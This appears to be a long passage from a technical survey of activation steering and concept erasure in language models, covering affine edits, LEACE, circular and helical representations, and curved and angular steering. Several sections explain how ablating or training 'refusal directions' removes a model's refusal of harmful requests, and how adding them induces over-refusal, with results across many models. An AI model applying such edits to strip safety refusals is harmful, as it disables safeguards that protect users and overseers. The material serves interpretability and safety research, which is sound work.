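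ACE and plain ablation differed most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. After ablation of the refusal direction, the model produced strings of digits and word fragments, while with ACE at α = 0 it produced coherent text. The researchers inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. According to the displacement formula, a large mean along the ablated direction would have this effect. But the evidence for coherence is limited to one printed example and the researchers' reading of the outputs, because the automatic judge scored only refusal.

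### Extending the edit to k directions

ACE carries over to several behaviours at once. Let μ₀ be the mean activation for neutral prompts and μ₁, …, μₖ the means for k behaviours. Put the differences bᵢ = μᵢ − μ₀ in the columns of a matrix B, and let P be the projector onto the subspace they span. The edit is then

h′ = h − P(h − μ₀) + Bα

where α is now a list of k numbers. With every entry at zero, the subspace part equals that of the neutral mean. With a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, it equals that of μᵢ.

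Setting two entries of α to 1 can overshoot if the behaviours overlap. For example, suppose the neutral mean is (6, 2) and the behaviours' means are (10, 2) and (10, 5), so that b₁ = (4, 0) and b₂ = (4, 3). Setting α = (1, 1) gives (14, 5). The first coordinate is 4 higher than in either behaviour's mean because the edit adds the shared component twice. Averaging the activations of prompts that show both behaviours would give a better target than adding the two differences.

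One might also want to reset some directions and protect others that overlap with them. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which edits the embeddings of image models, gives a formula for this. Let C hold the concept directions as columns, let G = CᵀC hold their overlaps, and let S be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each concept to erase and 0 for each concept to keep. The formula sets the erased scores to zero, and subtracting a reference point inside it turns it into a reset:

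h′ = h − CG⁺SCᵀ(h − μ₀)

With v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3) as before, and the reference set to zero for simplicity, both scores are 2. Ablating v₁ alone leaves (0, 1, 3) and lowers the score along v₂ to 0.8. The formula gives (0, 2.5, 3), which has a score of 0 along v₁ and still 2 along v₂. This moves the activation by 2.5 instead of 2, and the distance grows quickly as the directions overlap more. If the cosine between them were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the distance would be 6.4.

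### Moving one class onto another

ACE sets every activation's coordinate to a chosen value. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the smallest edit that makes the mean activation of one class equal to that of another. Their steering functions change only activations from the source class, such as those from toxic text. They prove that, among affine functions (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector) that match the means, translation by the difference between the class means has the smallest average squared displacement.

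If the only goal is to match the means, a single vector does so with the smallest average squared displacement, and a larger subspace can't improve on it. Any edit that matches the means, affine or not, must have an average displacement equal to the difference between them. The average squared displacement equals the squared length of this average plus the variance of the displacements, so it is smallest when every activation moves by the same vector.

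Matching means leaves the spread of the activations unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second edit, MiMiC, which also makes the covariance matrix of the source class equal to that of the target class. Writing c for the source class and t for the target class, the edit is

h′ = μₜ + W(h − μ_c), with W = Σ_c^(−1/2) (Σ_c^(1/2) Σₜ Σ_c^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_c^(−1/2)

In one dimension, W is the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. If the source has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the target has mean 6 and standard deviation 1, then a coordinate of 12 becomes 7 and a coordinate of 8 becomes 5. Shifting both by the difference in means would give 8 and 4. MiMiC's displacement depends on the activation and can span many directions, so no single steering vector can reproduce it.

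The benefit of matching covariances varied between tasks. In one experiment, a classifier predicted people's professions from embeddings of their biographies, and Singh and colleagues measured how much its rate of correct answers differed between men and women. For Llama2-7B embeddings, this gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 after the translation and 0.085 after MiMiC. Accuracy was 78.6%, 79.7% and 78.3%, respectively. In a second experiment, on dialect bias in sentiment classification, the two edits reduced bias by a similar amount.

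Singh and colleagues also used both the translation and MiMiC to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 Large. For each prompt they generated 25 continuations and counted how often a toxicity classifier flagged at least one. The rate fell from 25% to 16% with the translation and to 9% with MiMiC. Perplexity, measured by a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the translation and to 30.7 with MiMiC, so the stronger edit also reduced fluency more. All these edits require knowing which class an activation belongs to. For gender, they trained a small neural network that was right 96.8% of the time, and for toxicity they checked which class mean was closer.

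### The smallest edit that hides a concept

*LEACE* solves a related problem. Instead of moving one class onto another, it looks for the smallest affine edit after which no linear classifier can tell the classes apart, and it edits all activations without needing to know their class. The general formula has three steps. It first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It then projects out the directions that are correlated with the class labels, and finally it undoes the whitening. For two classes, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, this simplifies to

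h′ = h − v · vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where v is the difference between the class means and μ is the overall mean. Resetting the coordinate along v to its mean has the same formula without Σ⁻¹. Both edits move the activation along v only, but they disagree about how far.

Suppose that v points along the first axis. Let the first coordinate have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, let the second have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. *LEACE* then sets the first coordinate to the value predicted from the second, 10 + 1.6(h₂ − 3). At the point (13, 5), a mean reset moves the first coordinate from 13 to 10, while *LEACE* moves it from 13 to 13.2. Because *LEACE* uses the correlation, which a mean reset ignores, its average squared displacement is 1.44 rather than 4. The edit doesn't reintroduce the class difference, because the second coordinate has the same mean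 in both classes.

*LEACE* proves that its edit has the smallest average squared displacement for any length defined by an inner product, including ordinary distance. The edit also removes at most K − 1 directions, which are enough for K classes, so it removes at most one for a yes/no concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

The extra directions that iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes can change a study's conclusion. The part-of-speech comparison on BERT applied INLP and *LEACE* to one layer at a time to find out which layers rely on part-of-speech information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while *LEACE* had little effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. The *LEACE* result is easier to attribute to parts of speech, because many of the dimensions that INLP removed may have carried other information.

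### What linear unreadability does not promise

The guarantee covers classifiers that minimise a convex loss, such as logistic regression, but not every use of a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a score can still rank one group above the other when the group means are equal. Suppose nine in ten members of group A score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while everyone in group B scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a random member of A outranks a random member of B 90% of the time, and a cut-off at 0.5 would identify most of group A.

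A classifier trained after the edit can also reach the same outcome through other features. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT embeddings of biographies, and a classifier then predicted professions from them. The gap between men and women in its rate of correct answers fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158. Gender still could not be read linearly from the embeddings, so the classifier must have used features that correlate with both gender and profession.

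Hiding a concept also doesn't determine what the model does instead. Singh and colleagues argue that a model that can't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might even produce more toxic text, since the distinction also helps it avoid toxicity. To change behaviour, an edit has to push activations towards one side. Consistent with this, early trials in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* found that replacing the plain projection in ACE with *LEACE* didn't make control of refusal more uniform and often made it worse. A smaller displacement helps preserve other information, but it can leave too much of the original behaviour when steering. The *LEACE* paper calls for tests on narrower concepts that measure behaviour.

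### Comparing reference points

Besides zero and the mean, an edit can use the subspace component of another, randomly chosen input (resampling) or a constant learned by training. For a fixed reference point r, the displacement formula becomes ‖P(μ − r)‖² + tr(PΣ). For resampling it is 2tr(PΣ), because both the original and the replacement vary. The last column of the table uses a single direction along which the activations have mean 10 and standard deviation 2 before editing.

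| Replacement for the subspace part | Average squared displacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | ‖Pμ‖² + tr(PΣ) | 104 |
| Mean of the edited activations | tr(PΣ) | 4 |
| Mean of another class, at 6 | ‖P(μ − r)‖² + tr(PΣ) | 20 |
| Value from a random input | 2tr(PΣ) | 8 |
| Trained constant, at r | ‖P(μ − r)‖² + tr(PΣ) | Depends on r |

The mean gives the smallest mean squared displacement of any constant, but it isn't neutral either. Suppose the class mean is 10 for prompts that show a behaviour and 6 for prompts that don't. If half the prompts show it, the overall mean is 8, and resetting to that value gives every prompt an intermediate amount of the behaviour. If only a tenth show it, the overall mean is 6.4. The result depends on which prompts the researcher averaged, which is a good reason for ACE to use a class mean. The mean may also be a value that the model never produces. For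 example, a coordinate that is close to −5 on half the prompts and close to 5 on the other half has a mean near 0. Resampling always inserts a value that the model produces, although it may not fit with the rest of the activation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. It can delete information about the input, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as unlike anything in its training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model needed the component. To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that minimises the average difference between the edited and original models' predictions, which they find by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. They prove that no replacement independent of the input can give a smaller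 average difference, because a random replacement's average difference is the average over the constants it draws from, and the best constant does at least as well as that.

The test used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the trained constant added 11.1% as much loss as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Zero, resampling and the mean rank in the same order here as in the table. Most of a component's apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the same problem in cutting a model down to the parts that a task needs, where zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain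 good performance.

When a trained constant is used for steering, it makes more sense to train it on prompts unrelated to the behaviour that the edit should remove, since the edit should change nothing on those prompts. The constant is trained to keep the model's predictions unchanged, so training on prompts that include the behaviour will favour constants that preserve it.

Affine and zero ablation differ less in direct comparisons on steered models than in the RWKV example. *SteeringSafety* (2025) benchmarks both and measures, among other things, how steering refusal affects long-document question answering. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.306 unsteered, 0.300 after zero ablation and 0.311 after ACE, the affine edit. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.361 unsteered and 0.367 after either edit. All of these scores are multiples of 1/180, which suggests a test of 180 questions and a difference of at most two questions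 between the methods. Either the mean along the refusal direction was small in these models, or the extra shift from zero ablation did little harm. Both this benchmark and the ACE experiments edited a single direction, so neither tests the formula's prediction that the penalty for resetting to zero grows with k through ‖Pμ‖².

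## Which concepts cannot be controlled with one fixed vector?

A single fixed steering vector can increase or decrease refusal, but it cannot shift every day of the week to the next day. The days repeat in a cycle, and several language models represent them as seven points around a circle, in a plane inside the activation space. The direction from one day to the next is therefore different for each day.

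### One day later on a circle

Suppose the seven days of the week are spaced equally, 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, with Monday at (1, 0).

| Day | Position | Displacement to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (−0.377, 0.782) |
| Tuesday | (0.623, 0.782) | (−0.846, 0.193) |
| Wednesday | (−0.223, 0.975) | (−0.678, −0.541) |
| Thursday | (−0.901, 0.434) | (0, −0.868) |
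| Friday | (−0.901, −0.434) | (0.678, −0.541) |
| Saturday | (−0.223, −0.975) | (0.846, 0.193) |
| Sunday | (0.623, −0.782) | (0.377, 0.782) |

Each displacement δ has length 2 sin(25.7°) ≈ 0.87. The seven displacements sum to zero, because seven steps of one day lead back to the start. If we add the same vector w to every day, the average squared distance from the correct next day is

(1/7) Σ ‖δⱼ − w‖² = 0.753 + ‖w‖²

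The cross term vanishes because the average δ is zero. The error is smallest at w = 0, so the best constant shift is no shift. The vector that takes Monday exactly to Tuesday has an average squared error of 1.506, twice the error with no shift. It moves Friday to (−1.278, 0.348), which is closest to Thursday, the previous day.

A rotation gives the right answer for all seven days. If R is the matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees, z = Vᵀh the activation's two coordinates and c the centre of the circle, the edit is

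h′ = h + V(R − I)(z − c)

The displacement now depends on z and can point anywhere in the plane, so the edit needs both dimensions. It also needs the right centre c. The matrix R − I multiplies the length of every vector by 0.87, so an error in c causes an error 0.87 times as large in the result.

To set the day to Tuesday whatever it was before, we can clamp both coordinates to (0.623, 0.782). Clamping only the first to 0.623 isn't enough, because Tuesday and Sunday share that value and the result depends on the second coordinate. Wednesday becomes (0.623, 0.975), which is closest to Tuesday, but Saturday becomes (0.623, −0.975), which is closest to Sunday, and Monday becomes (0.623, 0), which is still closest to Monday. Choosing an axis without such ties wouldn't solve the problem, because clamping one coordinate still leaves the other unchanged.

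### Representing a concept and changing it

Representing a concept can take several dimensions even when changing the model's behaviour doesn't take several directions. The days of the week need two dimensions, but one fixed vector is enough to turn Monday into Tuesday if every prompt is about Monday. A concept can also lie along a single direction, yet no fixed vector can control it. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and we want to swap them. The displacements are −2 and 2, which sum to zero, so the best constant shift is again no shift. A reflection along that direction does work, and it has rank 1, but the shift it applies depends on the activation.

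| Intended change | Dimensions of the concept | An edit that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday becomes Tuesday | 2 | One fixed vector |
| Any day becomes Tuesday | 2 | Clamp of both coordinates |
| Any day becomes the next day | 2 | Rotation in the plane |
| Even and odd swap places | 1 | Reflection along one direction |

A long enough shift can also approximate the second row. Adding a vector longer than about 2.25 in Tuesday's direction moves every day closer in angle to Tuesday than to any other day. It also puts Tuesday itself more than 3.25 from the centre, so this works only if the model ignores distance from the centre.

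The number of classes in a concept doesn't determine how many dimensions it needs. If the seven days of the week each had their own perpendicular direction, their means would span six dimensions after subtracting the overall mean. If the means lay on a circle, they would span only two. By the result in *LEACE*, linearly erasing the day would remove six directions in the first case and two in the second. In both cases, a fixed vector can replace one known day with another, but it can't move every day to the next, because those seven displacements sum to zero and so can't all equal the same nonzero vector.

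### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for whether a multidimensional feature can be split into lower-dimensional ones. A feature is reducible if, after a rotation and a translation, it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as separate directions for dog breeds would be. A circle is not reducible, because its two coordinates are active together and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

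Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations that each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles, as did days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. The researchers found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

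A circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly, and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues therefore ran their interventions on the two larger models, in three steps:

1. They reduced the activation at the day or month token to its five leading principal components and trained a linear map from these to a unit circle.
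2. They replaced the circular coordinates with those of a different day or month.
3. They reset the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that no other copy of the original day could influence the answer.

The outcome measure was the difference in logit, the raw score behind a token's probability, between the original answer and the answer for the new day. In early layers, the edit had nearly the same effect as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with the new day. It also usually did better than copying in only the five principal components, but that comparison left the rest of the activation unchanged, so traces of the old day remained. The experiment shows that two coordinates can encode the day when the rest of the activation is neutral. It didn't test clamping a single direction, so the advantage of a plane over a line remains a prediction from the geometry.

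Two further results support the circle. Engels and colleagues set the coordinates to a grid of points with radii from 0 to 2 and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. They also repeated the intervention on Mistral 7B with the plane they had found using the sparse autoencoder, without the arithmetic prompts. At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01 for this plane and −2.58 for the plane fitted to the task, where more negative means a stronger switch to the new answer. When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the difference was −2.32 for the autoencoder's plane and 0.029 for the fitted plane, probably because the fitted plane had picked up details specific to layer 8.

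### A helix for numbers

Numbers combine a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, model the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 as a matrix C times nine functions of a:

a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A generalized helix represents a number by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the period-10 circle depends on the last digit, and the period-2 circle has just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. Adding 1 moves the activation a fixed step along the line and rotates the four circles by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees. The step along the line is the same for every number, but the shift produced by each rotation depends on the starting number, so one fixed vector cannot reproduce the whole change. Adding 10 is simpler because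 it leaves the positions on the first three circles unchanged, rotates the last by 36 degrees and moves ten steps along the line. The number of directions needed for a change therefore varies even within one concept.

The main test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that solves 80.5% of the two-number additions. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix's value for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose, averaged over 100 pairs of problems. For comparison, they also substituted the whole original activation or only its first nine principal components. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

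| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix beat the principal components on three tasks and lost on three. Flexibility alone probably does not explain its success on addition, because a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, and a polynomial with as many terms raised the logit by only 3.09. Division and multiplication seem to use information about the number that the helix leaves out. Principal components are therefore a strong baseline for testing claims about the exact shape of a concept.

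### Steering along a curve

If the values of a concept lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them passes through points that don't represent any value. For days of the week evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. The angle also changes unevenly along the straight path, which is closest to Tuesday or Wednesday for 29% of its length, compared with 67% for the arc.

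In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. Their four tasks ask for the day, month, letter or age that comes a given number of steps after another. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For every pair of answers, they then replaced the activation with 50 successive points, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two. Both paths start and end at the same points, so their outputs can differ only in between.

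Steering along the curve moved the model's probability through neighbouring answers in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between answers that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by adding up the distance between the steered output distributions and those the model produces without steering.

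| Task | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve was 2.8 times better on average. This matters for reaching an intermediate value, such as an age halfway between two others, but a straight shift reaches the endpoint equally well if the starting value is known. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage when a model has to produce numbers from a distribution with a given mean. Steering along the curve of means kept the predictions closer to the target distribution than steering along a straight path did.

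Wurgaft and colleagues' method needs labelled averages and a specified order for the values. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network so that distances in its output match the differences between the model's answers, which requires no labels for individual prompts. On the same four tasks, its paths were 12 times closer to natural outputs than the baselines for days and 2.4 times closer for months, but did worse for letters and ages. They also show that straight-line steering is a special case of their method, because a straight line is the shortest path when distance is measured in the ordinary way.

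The points between two days on the circle may not represent times of day. Engels and colleagues saw phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this with 22 clock times on each day in Llama-3.1-8B. The time of day shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the circle barely changed the model's prediction of the hour of an event. Steering with the part of the late-minus-early difference that lies outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

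Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring at constant speed at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, so the ring works more like seven classes than a continuous scale. The change was smoother at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, but that layer is close to the output, so the smoothness may mostly reflect probability shifting gradually between the seven answers. Gupta and colleagues also found that different contexts shift all seven days together without rotating them, so a rotation around one fixed centre would be slightly wrong in every context whose centre differs.

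For behaviours with no known curve, the evidence that curved steering works better than a fixed vector is mixed. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial kernel PCA, a form of PCA that can follow curved patterns, and takes steps of constant length in its coordinates. The direction and length of the resulting change in activation space depend on the starting activation. The paper compares this method with a shift along the difference of means in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On multiple-choice tests of four behaviours, the curved method had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, against 16 for the shift. On four traits in free text, it did better in three comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. One of those four was rudeness in Llama, where it raised the judge's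 score by 26.1 points, against 85.7 for the shift.

In Phi, the shift changed the four multiple-choice behaviours by at most 2.9 points, so part of the curved method's lead on these behaviours may come from a weak baseline. The curved method could also do better because it adapts to each activation, which could help even if the concept isn't curved. In synthetic data where Raval and colleagues controlled the curvature, the two methods performed similarly when curvature was low, and the shift fell behind as curvature rose. *PersonaManifold* (2026) also finds that curved and straight paths between personas nearly coincide where the activations lie on a locally flat surface.

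### Rotating within a fixed plane

A rotation can also be useful for a concept that has only one dimension. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a plane to change how strongly a direction is present without changing the activation's length. For the plane's first axis, b₁, Vu and Nguyen compute a difference of means at every layer and keep the one most similar to the others. The second axis, b₂, is the first principal component of all these candidates, made perpendicular to b₁. It therefore describes how the estimate of one feature varies across layers, and isn't a second concept.

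For a target angle θ, the edit is

h′ = h − Ph + ‖Ph‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

It replaces the part of the activation in the plane with a vector of the same length at angle θ. For example, coordinates (3, 4) become (5, 0) at 0 degrees, (0, 5) at 90 degrees and (−5, 0) at 180 degrees. Every activation then has the same angle in the plane, but differences in length remain, so the method lies between a clamp and a rotation by a constant amount. An adaptive version edits only activations with a positive coordinate along b₁.

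Vu and Nguyen tested rotating activations within a plane to control refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Over a full turn, the models went from refusing to complying and back. Rotating in random planes had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, so the choice of plane matters. But rotation controlled refusal no better than an ordinary shift with a well-tuned strength. Two of three measures were identical for the two edits in every model, and the third differed by at most two percentage points. This is expected because the models normalise activations before using them, and after normalisation a shift is also a rotation, by less than 180 degrees. Rotation is easier to tune, though, because it has one angle between 0 and 360 degrees instead of a separate unlimited strength for each layer.

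They also compared their fixed plane with the plane spanned by the activation h and the feature direction. Shifts and ablations move h within this second plane. The table gives the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model, over all the angles tested.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane, mean (max) | Activation–feature plane, mean (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
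| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

The fixed plane had the lower maximum in all six models and the lower mean in five. On 100-question versions of six general benchmarks, it preserved accuracy at most angles. The activation–feature plane caused large drops except near 90 degrees, where the edit amounts to an ablation. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to overlap with unrelated features, but the formula shows a more basic cause. The activation lies within that plane, so Ph = h, and at 0 degrees every activation becomes ‖h‖b₁. This gives every token the same direction and keeps only the norm of its original activation. A moderate shift never goes that far, so averaging over the whole circle makes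 the older methods look more fragile than they are in normal use.

The second axis of the fixed plane, b₂, can also affect accuracy. Two angles such as 100 and 260 degrees give the same coordinate along the feature direction and differ only along b₂. In Qwen2.5-3B, benchmark accuracy fell between 160 and 280 degrees, which includes 260 but not 100, so the loss depended partly on b₂. Vu and Nguyen suspect that another feature interferes in this small model. No single angle is safe for every task, either. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026), the accuracy of Angular Steering on competition mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 20.6% to 50.6% depending on its settings.

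## How many directions control refusal?

The claim that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions. They kept the difference vector that best changed refusal on validation prompts while changing little else. Ablating that vector's direction sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding the vector made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

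Arditi and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof. It shows that each model has at least one such direction, but not that it has only one. They also say the direction's meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Later work has tested three claims that are easy to confuse:

- One direction is enough to control refusal.
- Many different directions are each enough.
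- Several directions must be edited together, because no single one is enough.

The first two claims can both be true. The third contradicts them only if all three refer to the same kind of refusal and the same standard of control.

Ablating any one of many directions can stop a model from refusing, even when refusal depends on only one quantity. Suppose a model refuses when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, so refusal depends only on the coordinate along (1, 1), and harmful prompts have coordinates (0.8, 0.8), which sum to 1.6. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 0.8), so the model no longer refuses. Ablating the second has the same effect, and so does ablating any of the infinitely many directions between the two axes, which leaves a sum between 0 and 0.8.

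Now suppose the model refuses when either coordinate is greater than 0.4, and harmful prompts lie at (1, 0) or (0, 1). Ablating a direction (c, s) of length 1 leaves the prompt at (1, 0) with a first coordinate of s², and the prompt at (0, 1) with a second coordinate of c². Since c² + s² = 1, at least one of these is 0.5 or more, so the model still refuses that prompt. Preventing both refusals requires ablating the whole plane.

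### Training a direction instead of averaging

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions by gradient descent in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Their training objective rewards a direction for two effects: ablating it should reduce refusal of harmful requests, and adding it should increase refusal of harmless ones. It also penalises any change that the ablation makes to the model's answers on harmless prompts. If p is the unedited model's probability distribution over the next token and q is the edited model's, the penalty is

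KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

averaged over the tokens of the answer. It is zero when the edit leaves every prediction unchanged. Increasing its weight reduced side effects up to a point, after which the trained direction no longer controlled refusal well.

Ablating the trained directions reduced refusal about as much as ablating the difference of means, but it lowered accuracy less on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

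| Model | No edit | Difference of means ablated | Trained direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

On average, training reduced the loss in accuracy by 40%, with reductions ranging from 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B to 61% in Qwen 2.5 14B. Both edits have rank 1, so some of the damage from ablating a difference of means comes from a poor estimate of the direction, not from the number of directions.

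In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, TruthfulQA was also the test on which ablation consistently lowered scores. The largest model in each of their five families lost between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points, while scores in general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed little. They suggest that TruthfulQA overlaps with refusal because it includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. If so, ablation lowered the scores by changing a related behaviour instead of reducing general ability.

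### Cones in which each direction works alone

To find out whether refusal directions are unique, Wollschläger and colleagues trained sets of k perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₖ and considered all combinations with non-negative coefficients:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

This region is a cone. With k = 2 it is a quarter of a plane, and with k = 3 it is an eighth of a three-dimensional space. The cone excludes negative coefficients because adding a reversed refusal direction would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it. The aim was for every direction in the cone to control refusal by itself, so the training covered both the basis directions and random directions between them.

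Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension rose, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the decline was severe at five dimensions. They suggest that larger models have room for more such directions because their activations have more coordinates, with 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

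Every edit in this test has rank 1, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't mean that controlling refusal takes a rank-5 edit. It doesn't establish that the model has five refusal features either. Suppose the model uses only the coordinate along one direction w, harmful activations lie along w, and the k basis directions all make the same angle with w. Ablating one basis direction then removes 1/k of the coordinate, which is half for k = 2 and a fifth for k = 5. A model with this single refusal feature would therefore also have a cone whose edges weaken as its dimension grows.

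One experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that different directions in the four-dimensional cone work on different prompts. For each prompt, the researchers compared the most effective of several directions with the best of several responses sampled randomly from one edited model. Varying the direction had the larger effect with few attempts, but the advantage disappeared with many.

### Perpendicular directions that still interact

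Ablating one of two perpendicular directions can change how much later layers write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. On 128 harmful instructions, they measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the last token's activation at every layer, with and without ablating the other direction. In later layers, ablating either direction lowered the activation's similarity to the other.

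They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v satisfy it if ablating v leaves the cosine similarity between r and the activation unchanged at every layer considered, and the same holds with r and v exchanged. In symbols, with h⁽ˡ⁾ the ordinary activation at layer l and h̃⁽ˡ⁾ the activation when v is ablated at every layer,

cos(h⁽ˡ⁾, r) = cos(h̃⁽ˡ⁾, r)

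The training loss penalised the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over the first 90% of layers. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference of means and of the independent directions found before it. Training found several such directions, and ablating any one of them reduced refusal far more than ablating a random vector did. The effect weakened with each new direction, either because the growing list of constraints made training harder or because the model has few such directions.

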